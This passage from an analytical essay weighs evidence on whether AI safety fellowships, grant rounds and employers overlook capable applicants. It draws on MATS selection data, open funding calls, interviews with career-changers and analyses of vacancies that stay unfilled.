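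The records show that mentors almost never ranked applicants who had only just made the cut, so they would presumably have ranked even fewer of those below it. This suggests that the scoring step discarded few applicants whom mentors would have wanted. But the mentors may have been able to see the scores, and they might have underrated the same people the scoring system did, such as outsiders with unusual CVs.

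Another 63 people were on the waiting list, meaning mentors had ranked them but MATS had not offered them a place. They are the clearest sign of a shortage of places at MATS, because the vetting had worked, at least by the mentors' own standards. A lottery among them would also meet much of Kidd's objection, since their mentors had already considered them worth ranking.

#### How well applications predict performance

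MATS's application data predicted fairly little about how well its fellows would do. In three earlier cohorts, everything MATS had recorded about the fellows when they applied explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings. With predictions that weak, MATS almost certainly rejected some people who would have done better than some it accepted. The number is unknown because mentors rated only the fellows.

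A standard coding test strongly influenced who got in, but among fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The test may have wrongly excluded good researchers, but the result could look the same if the test had worked and nearly everyone admitted could code well enough. Similarly, height barely predicts which professional basketball players are best, but only because teams hardly ever sign short ones. Admitting a few people with low test scores would show which explanation is right.

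#### Ties to the field

Prior connections mattered less at MATS than critics might expect. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) covers 86 fellows from the cohort before summer 2026. Nearly two thirds got in without a referee from an AI safety organisation. Mentors gave the 32 who had one an average of 7.65 out of ten, against 7.31 for the rest. Once the analysis accounted for the application reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions of the mentors' ratings.

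In the larger analysis, however, referees from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. Such a referee may therefore help an applicant get in without telling the programme much that it couldn't learn from the rest of the application. The sample is small, and the gap in ratings could be due to chance. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning scored about half a point lower than those without one, which might reflect their ability or the preferences of mentors from inside the field.

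#### What happened to the fellows

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the public profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found that about 80% had stayed in the field. He covered only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he warned readers to treat the figures as a rough guide.

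These rates are impressive, but a programme that picks people determined to work on AI safety would have a high rate even if it taught them nothing. Thomas-Walters pointed out that in a survey answered by only 46% of MATS alumni, 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way in. She also noted that a graduate who gets a job adds to the field only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have found someone equally good.

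Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to speed people up. He cited alumni who said their publications would possibly or probably not have happened without it, and Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without it. Kidd also argued that the best applicants would take a permanent job if they could get one, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. His point is reasonable, but it also helps the critics a little, because employers hadn't yet hired these people and many did once MATS had trained and vouched for them.

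MATS seems both to create talent and to reveal it. In a late 2025 survey of 123 alumni (MATS, 2026), 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni who were doing well were more likely to answer, and one person could give several answers. The improved skills suggest that training created some of the talent. The other benefits suggest that some fellows were already capable and needed somebody to vouch for them.

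### Open calls for research

Large funders have also invited strangers to apply for research money. In an early example, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, as well as fellowships for graduate students. Applicants needed no experience of alignment research and could expect an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

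In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did something similar with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics to apply. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within about two weeks. A professor with no contacts in the field could write that in an afternoon, which removes one practical barrier. The terms of both calls show that funders wanted newcomers, but not how many good ones they found.

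UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 for full applications and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the initial applications. Partners including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, have raised the total available for the project to £27 million.

The field is too small for many of those 466 institutions to be AI safety organisations. Academics will evidently apply when a funder they recognise asks them to, which weakens the argument that outsiders are scarce because they aren't interested. The institute also thought 101 proposals were worth a closer look. But the count doesn't show how many of the 60 recipients had worked on alignment before, and their projects are too recent to judge. The round is good evidence of unmet demand and some evidence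 of talent that a narrower search would have missed.

Some people who run open grant rounds admit that they turn down good applicants. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, funds projects in many fields, including AI. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that it received 654 applications and funded 42. Alexander told the rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that the evaluators had turned some down only because they couldn't study the idea in enough depth to feel comfortable. He also cited money and complicated conflicts of interest as reasons, so a few applicants may have been rejected because they knew the evaluators.

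The organisers of an AI safety workshop wrote in *Lateral workshop applications* that they had surely rejected a handful of people because they misread how those people presented their backgrounds. They had interviewed nearly every applicant who could set out the field's priorities clearly. That is a sensible test of preparation, but much easier to pass for someone who already reads the forums. Both accounts are unusually frank evidence of missed talent from the people who missed it, though neither includes a number.

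### Experienced people who could not get in

The two job-seekers who had asked employers how they hire generalists published a second set of interviews in 2026, this time with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who hire or match candidates. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, policy, law, health care and operations. Thirteen interviewees called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

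One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, with two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another did weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer hadn't read the earlier work. At least three people had left secure, well-paid jobs to make the move. Seven no longer felt able to continue, and five had started building their own projects instead.

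The interviewers found most of these people through their first article, which was about problems with hiring, so those who had struggled were more likely to come forward. They didn't separate people who had since found work in the field from those still looking, and no one tested whether the candidates would have been good at the jobs. Taken alone, the complaints show unmet demand from experienced people, and some frustration that any competitive job market would produce.

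The employers' answers are stronger evidence, because employers had no obvious reason to make themselves look bad. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and how fluently they used its vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble understanding credentials from outside the field. An employer that can't judge 15 years of experience in another profession will probably miss some good people.

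One hiring manager said that each round usually contained at least 20 people who looked ready to advance. But another organisation tried out candidates with impressive records in operations and found them surprisingly weak, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Some experienced people who feel overlooked may therefore be less suitable than their CVs suggest, and the organisation could easily have missed its best candidate if it had chosen from CVs alone.

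Some applicants give up because they can't tell how close they came to getting a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many programmes send the same letter to everyone they reject, so someone who narrowly missed out may conclude that she was never close. A programme with a waiting list already knows who came close and could tell them with almost no effort.

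#### One designer's account

A woman who designs AI products made a more serious complaint in *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, published under a pseudonym in 2026. She wanted to work on AI safety and animal welfare, and had started well, with a hackathon, a fellowship, a product and invitations to speak about it. One organisation then rejected her from its programmes three times in nine months. She says a friend later showed her a fundraising document from the organisation that had a section about her product and a link to her website, though the organisation had played no part in making the product. The organisation's leader then asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer, which isn't her job.

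This is one person's uncorroborated account. She names neither herself nor the organisation, and the organisation hasn't had a chance to give its side. It might have presented her product as an example of work in the area without claiming it as its own, and might have had good reasons to prefer other applicants.

If her account is accurate, it suggests missed talent, though a good product doesn't prove that she suited the programmes. She also says that a programme on responsible AI design accepted her and that an award from outside the movement is paying for her next project, so at least two other evaluators valued her work. But a shortage of vetting capacity can't explain the case, because the organisation knew her and had seen what she could do when it turned her down.

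She suspects sexism. She found only two women among 31 technical staff at another AI safety organisation that had rejected her, and two among the 12 fellows in a programme that had also rejected her. Those shares are low, but they can't show that selection was biased unless we also know the share of women among equally qualified applicants. A course also turned her down and advised her to take its non-technical version first, then rejected her from that too.

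### Jobs that stay empty

Employers often receive hundreds of applications and still leave a job open for months. One post drew 670 applications, according to the 2026 interviews. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of organisations' published writing on hiring and found the same pattern in generalist jobs, where employers often judged almost none of the hundreds of applicants suitable.

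The vacancies and the applicants are often at different levels. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, so the field has plenty of junior researchers. It is short of research managers, information security specialists, grantmakers, senior operations staff, people who combine technical knowledge with political experience, and senior researchers who can supervise the junior ones. Anecdotes gave Żurek the impression that candidates for senior operations jobs were mostly either juniors committed to the mission or senior people who didn't share it.

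Experienced supervisors are in the shortest supply, according to John Teichman's 23 interviews with employers, research leads and funders, held for MATS in late 2025. An organisation with too few of them can't train anyone, so it hires only people who can work alone from the start. It then relies heavily on a reference from someone it knows, because it can't risk a bad hire. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

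This explains how a field could need people and still turn away good ones. Someone who would be excellent after six months of supervision is no use to an organisation with nobody to supervise her. The employer may have judged her correctly, so she isn't a false negative in the ordinary sense. More supervisors or a training programme would help her, but better vetting wouldn't.

Teichman's interviewees also described what applicants lack. For technical jobs, they wanted the ability to navigate large existing codebases and, above all, "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems without much guidance. For policy jobs, they wanted direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how rules are made. These are mostly real gaps that an outsider would have to fill.

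Outsiders could, however, already supply experience of government. A reader of the career-changer interviews, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told her that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. Nobody said this about a particular vacancy, and it may be a minority view. But if employers want people who understand government while others in the field dismiss them, someone is overlooking talent that already exists.

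Żurek reported that many research fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, even though many accept under 3% of applicants, and that at least a few policy fellowships also leave places unfilled. The unfilled places mean that either too few applicants were good enough or reviewers didn't recognise some who were. Żurek thought the programmes were probably losing promising people, partly because reviewers have so little time for each application and partly because even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well. She had been in the field for four months when she wrote this, and warned that much of her material came from a few sources, mainly Coefficient Giving and MATS.

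Readers objected most to what Żurek wrote about fieldbuilders, the people who attract, train and place new recruits. She thought there were almost no pools of candidates with such experience outside AI safety, except perhaps among effective altruist organisers. One reader found this astounding, noting that the Sierra Club has organised environmentalists for 130 years and has chapters in every American state, and that labour, religious and civil rights movements employ thousands of people who do similar work. Żurek answered that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to find them, since few have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles.

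Her answer attributes the apparent shortage of talent to employers searching too little. An experienced union organiser would still have to learn about AI safety, and Żurek thought even a junior fieldbuilder needed to know it deeply. An employer could find out how long that learning takes by hiring such an organiser. Thomas-Walters suggested collecting figures on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers advertise them again, and asking hiring managers why a search failed.
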